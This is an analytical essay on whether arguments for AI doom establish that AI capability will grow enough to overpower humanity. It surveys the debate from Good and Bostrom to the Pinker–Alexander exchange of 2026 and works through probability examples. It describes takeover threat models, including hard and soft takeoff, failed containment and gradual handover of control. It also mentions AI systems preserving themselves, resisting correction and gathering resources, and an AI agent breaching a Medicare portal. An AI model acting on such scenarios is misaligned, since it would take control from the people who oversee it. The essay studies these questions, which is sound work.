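# The capability-growth claim in arguments for AI doom: how each side addresses it, and what a direct rebuttal would need

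## The argument for AI doom and the claim about growing capability

An AI doom argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. People who have thought about the question for years disagree widely about the probability, or "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists public guesses ranging from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk.

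The usual arguments for AI doom depend on the capability-growth claim, which is that AI will become capable enough to overpower humanity. Defenders of these arguments say that critics attack motives, tone or far-fetched scenarios instead of addressing this claim. Critics say that defenders assume the growth instead of showing that it will happen. Both complaints are hard to judge because "growth" can mean five different things.

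### The premises

Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities keep rising.
2. They pass human level across most tasks.
3. That level is enough to overpower humanity.
4. The systems act against human interests.
5. Nobody stops them in time.

The capability-growth claim consists of premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 is about the systems' goals, and premise 5 is about how people respond.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the argument differently in *AI Survival Stories*, using only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the capabilities needed to threaten human survival, so their first premise covers the first three above. They describe two ways it could fail: a "technical plateau", in which the science turns out to be too hard, and a "cultural plateau", in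 which humanity bans the research. The cultural plateau is easy to forget in a debate among engineers. Because a ban is possible, even a proof that AI has no limit anywhere near human level would not show that the growth will happen.

They also allow a few thousand years for the claim to come true. On that scale, they can treat a shortage of training data as a delay. A critic who doubts that AI will overtake people by 2040 may not disagree with them.

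### From Good to 2025

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the worry to a 1951 text in which Alan Turing described machines that learn and improve, and then wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this growth in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (as quoted on organism.earth). This inference is conditional on such a machine existing, and is not a reason to think that anyone will build one. "Unquestionably" is also too strong, because the ability to design a better machine leaves open how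 much better the next one will be and how long it will take.

Good's conclusion was also hopeful. On the same page, he writes that human survival depends on building the machine early. His famous line that it would be the last invention people need ever make applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Nick Bostrom quotes in a book extract on Bookmate.

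Bostrom, a philosopher, made the proviso the main subject. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) argued that humans owe their position on Earth to their brains, not their muscles or teeth, which is the basis of premise 3. The 2014 book of the same name built a full case on this argument. An argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, gives the book's thesis as the claim that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is a serious possibility. This is much weaker than a prediction of extinction. Two further theses support premise 4. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

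By 2025 the argument had reached a wide public. Its best-known statements that year were the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi, a critic of the argument, finds in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that both follow the sequence Good and Bostrom developed, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment.

Three terms in this history are often confused. Superintelligence is a level of capability far above that of the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up. Suppose each generation of AI improves on the last by the same amount. If successive generations take 12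 months, then 10, then 8, progress is accelerating, and if that continues it is an intelligence explosion. If they take 12 months, then 14, then 17, progress is slowing and there is no explosion, even if AI is doing all the research.

### Five parts of the claim

| Part | Question | Role in the doom argument |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Are capabilities still rising? | Necessary, unless existing AI is already strong enough |
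| Height | How far do they rise? | Necessary: they must reach a level that could overpower humanity |
| Breadth | Across how many kinds of task? | Necessary for the abilities that bring power |
| Speed | How long does the rise take? | Not necessary, but it affects whether anyone can react |
| Self-acceleration | Does AI research by AI make progress keep speeding up? | Not necessary; one route to height and speed |

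Both sides use evidence for one part of the capability-growth claim to argue about another. El Louadi argues against the intelligence explosion from scaling laws, the regularities that connect a model's performance with the computing power and data used to train it. The curves are smooth over more than six orders of magnitude, with no upward bend. That counts against self-acceleration, at least up to the third quarter of 2025, when El Louadi's data end. The curves also support the claim that capability is growing, but they leave open how high it will go, since slow growth can reach the same level as fast growth. Cappelen and colleagues also cite scaling laws, but to suggest that massive increases in computing power could bring near-perfect accuracy and more ability to plan. A curve fitted to past models cannot by itself show how capable models will eventually become.

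Cappelen and colleagues credit the philosopher David Chalmers with a separate objection, about breadth. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate capacities that do not add up to one quantity, in which case "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, has a good answer, which is that an AI need only lead in the "crucial capabilities" for taking control, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. But this answer makes a takeover less certain. Superintelligence is more or less assumed to be sufficient for one, whereas a narrower AI might or might not be, and Sotala concedes that how capable an AI must be to pose a biological threat depends on how good the world's defences are at the time.

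The boldest claims about capability growth concern its speed. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff, which lasts "minutes, hours, or days", and a 2008 premise of Yudkowsky's that AI would reach superintelligence in weeks or less. Luuk objects that a smarter agent chooses better experiments but has to wait just as long for each result. In Luuk's model, intelligence is the probability β that the agent picks the most productive hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is productive, the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r, so an agent with β = 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. In the simulations, even an agent with β = 1 needed 902 units of time when tests were physical, compared with 9.4 when they were digital.

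The ninefold cap is partly an artefact of the scale. The scale defines 1 as the maximum intelligence, so the size of the cap depends on the number the modeller assigns to the weaker agent. The waiting time is the more robust result, but it concerns speed. Luuk counts months to years as slow, and an AI that took ten years to become strong enough to overpower humanity would still satisfy premise 3.

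### Height without an explosion

Premise 3 concerns a level of capability, which steady growth can reach as well as runaway growth. Barrett and Baum (2016) make this explicit in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* with a fault tree, an engineering diagram that traces an accident back to its causes through AND gates (every cause must be present) and OR gates (any one is enough). A hard takeoff, which is too rapid for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff, which leaves room for intervention, are both under the same OR gate.

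Their tree still includes recursive self-improvement at some pace, but other routes don't require it. In what Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because it benefits them, until the systems make all the decisions. Cappelen and colleagues describe millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. On that route, a ceiling at human level would not be enough to rebut the argument, though it would make premise 3 harder to defend.

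An intelligence explosion still matters to the argument because it affects the other premises. It would make very high capability more likely and leave less time to stop the systems. Barrett and Baum note that in a hard takeoff, nobody can adjust the AI once the takeoff has begun. So a critic who shows that an explosion won't happen lowers the probability of doom, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't refute the capability-growth claim.

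### A worked example

Take some invented figures. The chance that capabilities keep rising and pass human level (premises 1 and 2) is 0.9. Given that, the chance that this level is enough to overpower humanity is 0.7. Given both, the chance that the systems act against human interests is 0.4, and given all of that, the chance that nobody stops them is 0.5. Then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.126,

or about 13%. Each figure after the first is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.5, for instance, is the chance of failing to stop systems that are already strong enough to win, so the ease of switching off today's chatbots is weak evidence about it.

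Halving the growth figure to 0.45 also halves the result, to about 6%. Halving any other factor would do the same, but some factors are harder to halve than others. Lowering growth from 0.9 to 0.45 means going from odds of nine to one in favour to slightly worse than even, which requires evidence about eleven times as likely if growth stops short as if it does not. Lowering hostile action from 0.4 to 0.2 requires evidence 2.7 times as likely if hostile action does not occur as if it does. A critic who wanted to bring the total below 1% by changing only the growth figure would have to lower it to about 0.07.

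An easier way to reject the conclusion is to accept growth and dispute the later premises. If growth stays at 0.9 and sufficiency at 0.7, but hostile action is put at 0.05 and failure to stop it at 0.2, the product is 0.6%. Growiec and Prettner give similar cases in a table of inputs they chose to reproduce well-known people's estimates. To match LeCun's figure of under 0.01%, they set the chance of transformative AI, which outperforms humans at every economically valuable task, at 50% and each later step at 1%. To match the 10 to 20% estimate of Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, they made its arrival certain. The economists' inputs are illustrations, not LeCun's or Musk's own views, but they show that someone can expect growth without expecting doom. A critic who rejects premise 4 or 5 therefore does not need to dispute growth, and only a critic whose case depends on growth stopping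 can be faulted for not addressing it.

Such a critic also needs to be very confident. Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone who sees an 80% chance that a plateau of one kind or the other will save humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, this person must still believe that alignment or oversight would be at least 75% likely to work.

### More than one path

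A known weakness of multiplying a chain of premises is that it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a disaster requiring several conditions together can be no more probable than the least probable of them, while a disaster for which any one of several conditions is enough is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Sotala thinks that discussion of AI risk has dwelt too much on one story, in which a single AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, and that critics are right to find such a detailed story improbable. Sotala therefore proposes adding up the alternatives.

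Alternative routes can enter the argument in two places, with different effects. Barrett and Baum list six conditions that must all hold, including that superintelligence is possible, that someone builds a self-improving AI, and that containment fails. They give different routes to several of these conditions. For example, the self-improving AI could be a new design or a software copy of a human brain. Such routes make a single condition more probable, but all six must still hold. Someone who already considered all the routes to capability growth when giving it a probability of 0.9 doesn't need to revise that estimate.

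The other possibility is a second chain. Growiec and Prettner have one in their formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over decision-making, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that its goals start out right but it resists correction when they later go wrong. With every value at 0.5, the path where the goals are wrong from the start has a probability of 12.5%, and the path where they go wrong later adds 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Leaving out the second path would miss a third of the risk. Both paths depend on p₁, so halving it halves the total.

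An estimate of doom depends less on the growth claim if it includes paths that need less capability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which lesser AI-driven harms weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an independent path like this carries a 5% risk whether or not AI passes human level. Adding it to the example above raises the total from about 13% to 17%. Halving the probability of growth then lowers the total only to 11%, a fall of about a third. However, some of the extra paths lead to smaller disasters. Sotala counts catastrophes that kill ten million people alongside those that end human control, and only the latter belong in an estimate of doom.

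Writers on AI risk disagree about whether to split the argument into separate premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this method may bias readers towards estimates that are too low. Carlsmith agreed that this bias is a real danger, but replied that an undivided claim can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

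## Do critics of AI doom avoid the claim? The record of public exchanges

Much opinion journalism critical of the doom argument avoids the question of whether AI will become strong enough to overpower people, as the argument's defenders often complain. Only some of the sceptics who have explained their views at length avoid it. Steven Pinker does not, although the blogger Scott Alexander accused him of doing so in the autumn of 2026.

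Testing the complaint requires separating direct rebuttals from indirect arguments. A direct rebuttal is an argument or finding that, if right, makes the capability-growth claim less likely. An indirect argument is about the people, motives or history behind a claim. Many arguments are neither, such as those that dispute premise 4 by denying that AI will want to harm people.

### Pinker and Alexander

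The quarrel began in September 2026, when AI doom was in the news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public note. According to Ian Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends.

On 20 September Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, challenged Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate. He accused Pinker of making indirect arguments, or promoting others who made them, about the people who fear AI rather than about AI itself. These arguments were that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid.

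Pinker replied on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He declined the debate, saying that such events reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any unintended offence but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He denied attacking people and offered a list of four arguments as his real contribution.

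The first argument on the list is about capability. Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

Both objections here are direct. The point about quantity is close to Chalmers's objection about breadth, and Mike Brock's *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) makes a similar one. The remark about observation and experiment resembles Luuk's point that a smarter agent must still wait for its results, which more clearly limits how fast capability can grow than how far. The doom argument needs only an AI that could beat humanity, and such an AI might be ignorant of a great deal, so Pinker makes his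 case too easy by arguing against omniscience. The forum post *critique of existential threats chapter in enlightenment now* reproduces Phil Torres's earlier complaint that Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* attacked "a small village of straw men".

Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He says he needs no philosophical claim more ambitious than this, though he also cites evidence that different abilities rise together in people, animals and AI models.

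Alexander then traces Pinker's doubts about further progress back to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both men joined a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blog post from that July, records part of it. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

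The 2022 guess was wrong. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the time of the letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The 2023 remark is harder to judge, because someone can doubt that AI will improve exponentially and still expect it to improve. Alexander therefore goes beyond the evidence when he says that Pinker seems at each stage to have found any further gain in intelligence implausible.

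Pinker made forecasts about AI capability in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so he was not avoiding the subject. Alexander's evidence instead supports the criticism that Pinker addressed capability growth and got at least part of it wrong. That criticism is arguably more useful, because a forecast can be checked.

The letter also makes a stronger case that AI capabilities will keep growing than it does about how far they will grow. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen at any particular point, such as just below human level. That is a good reply to a critic who assumes a convenient ceiling, but it does not establish that the ceiling is high enough for AI to overpower humanity.

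Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The essay opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. He also notes that 2027, which *AI 2027* gave as the most likely year when it was published, was about six weeks away when the essay appeared, though the forecasters' median estimates were somewhat later.

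An opening like this is fair criticism of a scenario, but it does little to rebut the general claim. If 2027 passes without the expected breakthrough, that will be evidence against very fast growth but not against slower growth. The passage that Pinker quotes also puts extinction in 2030, not 2027.

Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, picks out several other points from the exchange, including Pinker's dismissal of extinction probabilities as "moods with decimal points". It also picks out his claim that AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity is a safeguard against catastrophe, to which Alexander replies that people will hand over the power themselves. Michael Shermer's podcast episode with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

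| Pinker's point | What it disputes | Does it meet the capability-growth claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not one quantity | Breadth | Yes |
| Knowledge needs observation and experiment | Mainly speed | Yes, for fast growth |
| AI will probably not improve exponentially | Speed | Yes, for fast growth |
| *AI 2027* is far-fetched and its date is close | One scenario | Barely |
| Extinction odds are "moods with decimal points" | The estimates | No |
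| AI depends on chips and power that people supply | Whether high capability is enough to win | Yes, at premise 3 |
| Intelligence need not bring a desire for power | The systems' goals | No |

Pinker had discussed another objection to premise 3 by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who published the exchange in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*. Hanania had argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, meaning that each gain in intelligence brings less benefit than the one before.

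Critics accuse defenders of avoidance too. In his March 2023 blog post *Thursday assorted links*, the economist Tyler Cowen called Alexander's account of his views "a gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored his points that AI development is happening anyway, that China matters, that nobody can quantify the uncertainty, and that people cannot make AI much safer until they have seen more of it. It is reasonable to want answers to these points, but none of them disputes capability growth, and the first more or less assumes it. Cowen and Alexander each thought the other had failed to address his argument because they were arguing about different premises.

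### Five indirect arguments

The indirect arguments that Alexander complained of are common enough. They come in five main varieties, and the replies to them vary in quality.

**Commercial motive.** The standfirst of Philip Ball's article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Alexander replied to this sort of claim on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He distinguishes three supposed motives for companies to promote the idea: to advertise their software, since anything clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work; to draw attention away from plagiarism and water use; or to get rules that leave the market to a few large firms.

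Alexander's best evidence is how early one person discussed the danger and another's willingness to risk money to speak freely. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also points to surveys in which academic researchers share the worry. He carelessly lists Geoffrey Hinton among experts with no tie to a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Hinton probably believes the warning, though, since he resigned to give it.

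All of this is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong about how far a technology will go. Against the capability-growth claim, the motive argument is legitimate only as a reason to discount evidence that only the companies can see. An unpublished result from a firm selling the product deserves some suspicion, but the firm's motives are no reason to doubt a mathematical proof that anyone can check by computer.

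Critics can face the same suspicion. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the online attack on people who warn about AI, but he concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. If both sides have paid advocates, a reader learns little about AI from finding out who pays them.

**Psychology and religion.** Duncan describes the community around Yudkowsky as one that produced salvation stories, abusive experiments and a fondness for autocracy, and uses chapter titles such as "The prophet". Other critics explain the fear of AI as projection by technology executives, who imagine a machine with their own vices. Alexander mocked this theory in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) by applying it to black holes. In his parody, superstar physicists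 suck up university money that should go to the arts, so they imagine stars that suck up everything nearby. He argues that people can find such resemblances anywhere, including in true theories.

The joke works against arguments that consist only of a resemblance. It works less well against Duncan, who describes what people did and whose stated reason is that former members of the community now want the public to trust them on AI. Bad judgement in the past is a reason to rely less on someone's judgement now, but it doesn't settle whether the next model will be better than the last.

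Some critics argue that worrying about AI doom distracts from present harms. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Zack Korman argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Alexander had earlier parodied a similar argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu by saying that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that the parody fails because present climate change leads to more climate change, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence.

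Norman's objection addresses the weak point of the distraction argument. Present harms are a reason to ignore a later danger only if that danger is unlikely or can wait, and whether it is unlikely depends partly on capability growth. The argument therefore needs a direct rebuttal of the capability-growth claim. Korman's own example, an AI agent that can break into a government website, gives the argument little support because it doesn't obviously show that AI capability has stopped mattering.

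*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tests the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other worries, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern whichever headlines they read. This is decent evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about legislators or research funders, who have limited time and budgets and might still neglect one problem for the other. Whether talk of extinction distracts people also has no bearing on how likely superintelligence is.

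**Science fiction.** El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging company Signal, saying that talk of "science-fiction scenarios" diverts the public while a few companies concentrate computing and economic power. If the objection is that any one detailed scenario is improbable, Sotala agrees and adds up many possible routes instead. Resemblance to fiction is not itself a reason to expect less capable machines, since novelists wrote about trips to the Moon before people went there.

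**Failed prophecies.** The title of Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) likens fear of AI to an earlier alarm. Defenders can answer with a list of failed reassurances, as Alexander did with Pinker's. Past forecasts of AI capability are more relevant than past alarms about disease or the end of the world, which involved no forecast of what computers would be able to do. The AI forecasts can show whether pessimists or sceptics have understood the technology better.

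A critic who uses an indirect argument may also have direct ones. El Louadi calls the fear of extinction an ideological distraction, but in the same paper he argues that progress is becoming more expensive. On his figures, yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Gains must shrink as scores approach the test's maximum of 100%, so the figures overstate the decline. This is still a direct argument, and a defender who replied only to the part about ideology would also be avoiding the question of capability growth.

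### When an indirect argument is evidence

Critics have a serious defence of arguing indirectly. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a well-known version of it in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He distinguished an inside view, which takes the arguments for superintelligence on their merits, from an outside view, which looks at who is making them and what they resemble. As an illustration, he described a group in robes and beads, living in a remote compound, who come to your door with arguments you cannot refute about the arrival of a UFO. In his view, you are right to send them away, because the argument may have a flaw that you are not clever enough to find.

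Cegłowski also objected to the claims about self-acceleration and speed. He argued that nobody can improve their own mind by operating on the part of the brain that does brain surgery, and that minds take years of contact with the world to develop. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, identifies his main concern as distraction from near-term misuse and his secondary concern as how worrying about AI risk looks from outside. It then deals separately and in detail with his inside arguments about whether the core idea is right.

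How much an outside argument should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader was relying on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think the capability-growth claim is 50% likely to be true. An expert then warns you about it, and you judge that such a warning is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Your odds rise to four to one, or 80%. You later learn that the expert would have given the same warning in either case, because it sells software. You should then go back to 50% but no lower, since you have lost evidence for the claim without gaining any against it.

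Cegłowski's comparison with a cult is more ambitious, because it lowers the probability you start from. If you think only one in twenty claims of this kind turns out to be true, the same expert's warning raises your estimate to about 17%. This is a legitimate way to reason, and it may be the best one available to someone with no time to study the subject.

The outside view judges a prediction by the record of similar predictions, so the result depends on which ones count as similar. Prophecies of the end of the world have all failed so far, but in the doom argument that prophecy is the conclusion, and capability growth is only one of the steps leading to it. Many people expect much more capable AI and look forward to it, and their forecast resembles other forecasts of technical progress more than it resembles prophecies of the end of the world. The outside view may therefore be a reason to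 doubt doom while giving much less reason to doubt growth. It also carries less weight as evidence accumulates, because a reader who has watched models improve for several years can weigh what they did, while a reader who has seen no results from AI has little to go on except general experience.

### What several hundred podcast guests argued

Open letters and opinion pieces are a poor sample because quarrels get attention. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses a broader one, almost every episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews with guests who include AI researchers, executives and prominent writers.

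The method breaks an opinion into a chain of reasons. Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They identified the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. When a guest left out a premise that the argument needed, the models added it and marked it as implicit. Two models did every step separately, and a third compared their answers and wrote a final version. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains from thirty of the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation.

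The result was 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned human extinction: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The disagreements were disproportionately about the future. Forecasts made up about 11% of the premises in these pairs but 26% of the root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on another disagreement. Facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. The two sides mostly did not dispute values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable.

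To identify the optimists' arguments, Koçak and colleagues grouped the chains by causal mechanism and then sorted the mechanisms under five questions.

| Question | Optimistic chains |
|---|---|
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control of it? | 29 |
| How quickly can decisive capability emerge? | 21 |
| Will AI protect humanity or replace it? | 20 |
| Is precaution premature? | 19 |
| Is the danger human misuse, and not AI acting by itself? | 12 |

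These add up to 101, more than the number of optimistic conclusions, so there is some double counting. Roughly a fifth of the optimistic arguments are about how capability will develop. The largest group is about motives and control (premises 4 and 5).

Only 8 of the 101 chains are openly indirect. In two, sceptics blame fear of doom on a century of robot fiction. In one they blame it on male status anxiety, and in another they compare doom talk to religion. In the other four, they argue that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out real concerns. On this podcast, at least, sceptics were far more likely to argue about what AI will do than about the people who fear it.

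The 21 chains about capability do not all dispute the same thing. In ten, critics argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which leaves the longer term open. In six, they deny that AI will improve itself explosively or take over quickly, citing the complexity of real systems, the years needed to build computing infrastructure, or bottlenecks in research. Three concern what AI could do with a given level of capability. In one of these, the argument is that even a superintelligence would depend on human infrastructure and would die out if civilisation collapsed. In the last two, critics argue that gradual development lets engineers add safeguards as they go. This is an argument about safety, and it accepts that capability will grow.

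So 19 of the 21 address some part of the capability-growth claim, but most of them address the speed of growth or self-acceleration. Hardly any argue that AI will reach a permanent ceiling too low to threaten anyone. The researchers also relied partly on their own judgment to sort the mechanisms under the five questions, and a different reader would move a few chains. For example, two chains listed under precaution rest on the view that general intelligence is far off or that its timing is very uncertain, and could as easily count as arguments about capability.

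The sample is biased toward reasoned argument, because a host who has three hours will usually ask a guest to explain an opinion, while a columnist has less room and may want a livelier target. The interviews also go back to 2018. Doubting a near-term path to superintelligence then was a different judgement from doubting it after the results of 2026, and some of those ten guests may have changed their minds.

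LeCun's interview shows why it is often wrong to say that a critic is avoiding the claim. He accepted that capabilities would grow, and argued about how fast and with what consequences. He said that superintelligence would emerge gradually, through a series of slightly smarter systems, with engineers adding guardrails at each stage and well-behaved AIs available to fight any that went rogue. In a separate episode, Yampolskiy in effect replied that systems would keep improving and modifying themselves, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

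## Do the doom arguments assume the growth they need?

Critics complain that people who predict doom take it for granted that AI will become strong enough to cause it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is a good test case because critics often treat it as the standard statement of the doom argument.

The complaint is about half right. The book's title is a conditional, so it doesn't assume growth. The authors' demand for a worldwide ban does depend on growth, but they argue for growth only briefly, mostly from the past record of AI research. They come closest to assuming what they need when they claim that a gap will separate AI that is safe to test from AI that is strong enough to win.

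### What a conditional has to prove

The full thesis is narrower than the title. It covers a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like today's understanding of AI, as quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review on the law and policy site Lawfare.

Yudkowsky and Soares need to show only that a superintelligence of this kind would kill everyone if anyone built it. They can leave open whether anyone will build one, when, and by what technical route, just as an engineer can show that a village would flood if the dam above it broke without finding a crack in the dam. They never explain how to get from a chatbot to a superintelligence, which is a real omission, but it doesn't affect their conditional claim.

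They have less freedom about the pace of growth, because pace may affect the odds of survival. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 95% if it arrived in a sudden jump, but only 50% if it arrived gradually, after years of practice on slightly weaker systems. If the chance of a jump is 30%, the overall probability is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635,

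or about 64%. To raise that to 90%, the chance of a jump would have to be about 89%. An author who wants near-certainty must therefore show either that a jump is very likely or that gradual growth is almost as deadly.

The case for a ban depends on how likely someone is to build a superintelligence, as well as on what would happen if they did. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, as Collier reports in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*. If nobody would have built a superintelligence anyway, this rule would restrict chip ownership for no benefit. A similar distinction comes from a commenter on the post *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista*, who thinks the clearest arguments concern what happens if modern methods succeed in producing AI with general abilities,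 but the claim that matters most for decisions concerns what happens if development merely continues. Getting from the first to the second requires an estimate of the chance that the methods succeed.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true* (the letters are the book's initials), argues that with stakes this large, a non-negligible probability of doom is enough to justify the ban. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, calculating that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, a chance of just over 1% that someone builds it is enough to create a 1% chance of extinction.

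This is a good argument for doing something, but a weaker one for this particular ban. The ban would burden everyone whether or not it prevented anything, and milder measures might remove much of a 1% risk. If superintelligence is a century away, a ban that starts in 2090 would protect people about as well as one that starts now. There is no exact threshold, but to justify such a drastic measure today, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that superintelligence is fairly likely within decades, which requires an argument for capability growth.

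### The authors' case that someone will build it

Proponents of the doom arguments do give a case for capability growth. Kraus quotes their forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point" and identifies three premises behind it: some company executives plan to build it and would profit from it, AI that automates AI research could advance the industry quickly, and no law of physics prevents silicon minds from matching biological ones.

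The point about physics rules out one possible limit, but it doesn't show that people will find a way to build such a mind. The plans and profits show that people will try. The premise about automated research is itself a claim about growth, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised arguments for an intelligence explosion for assuming that such growth would continue.

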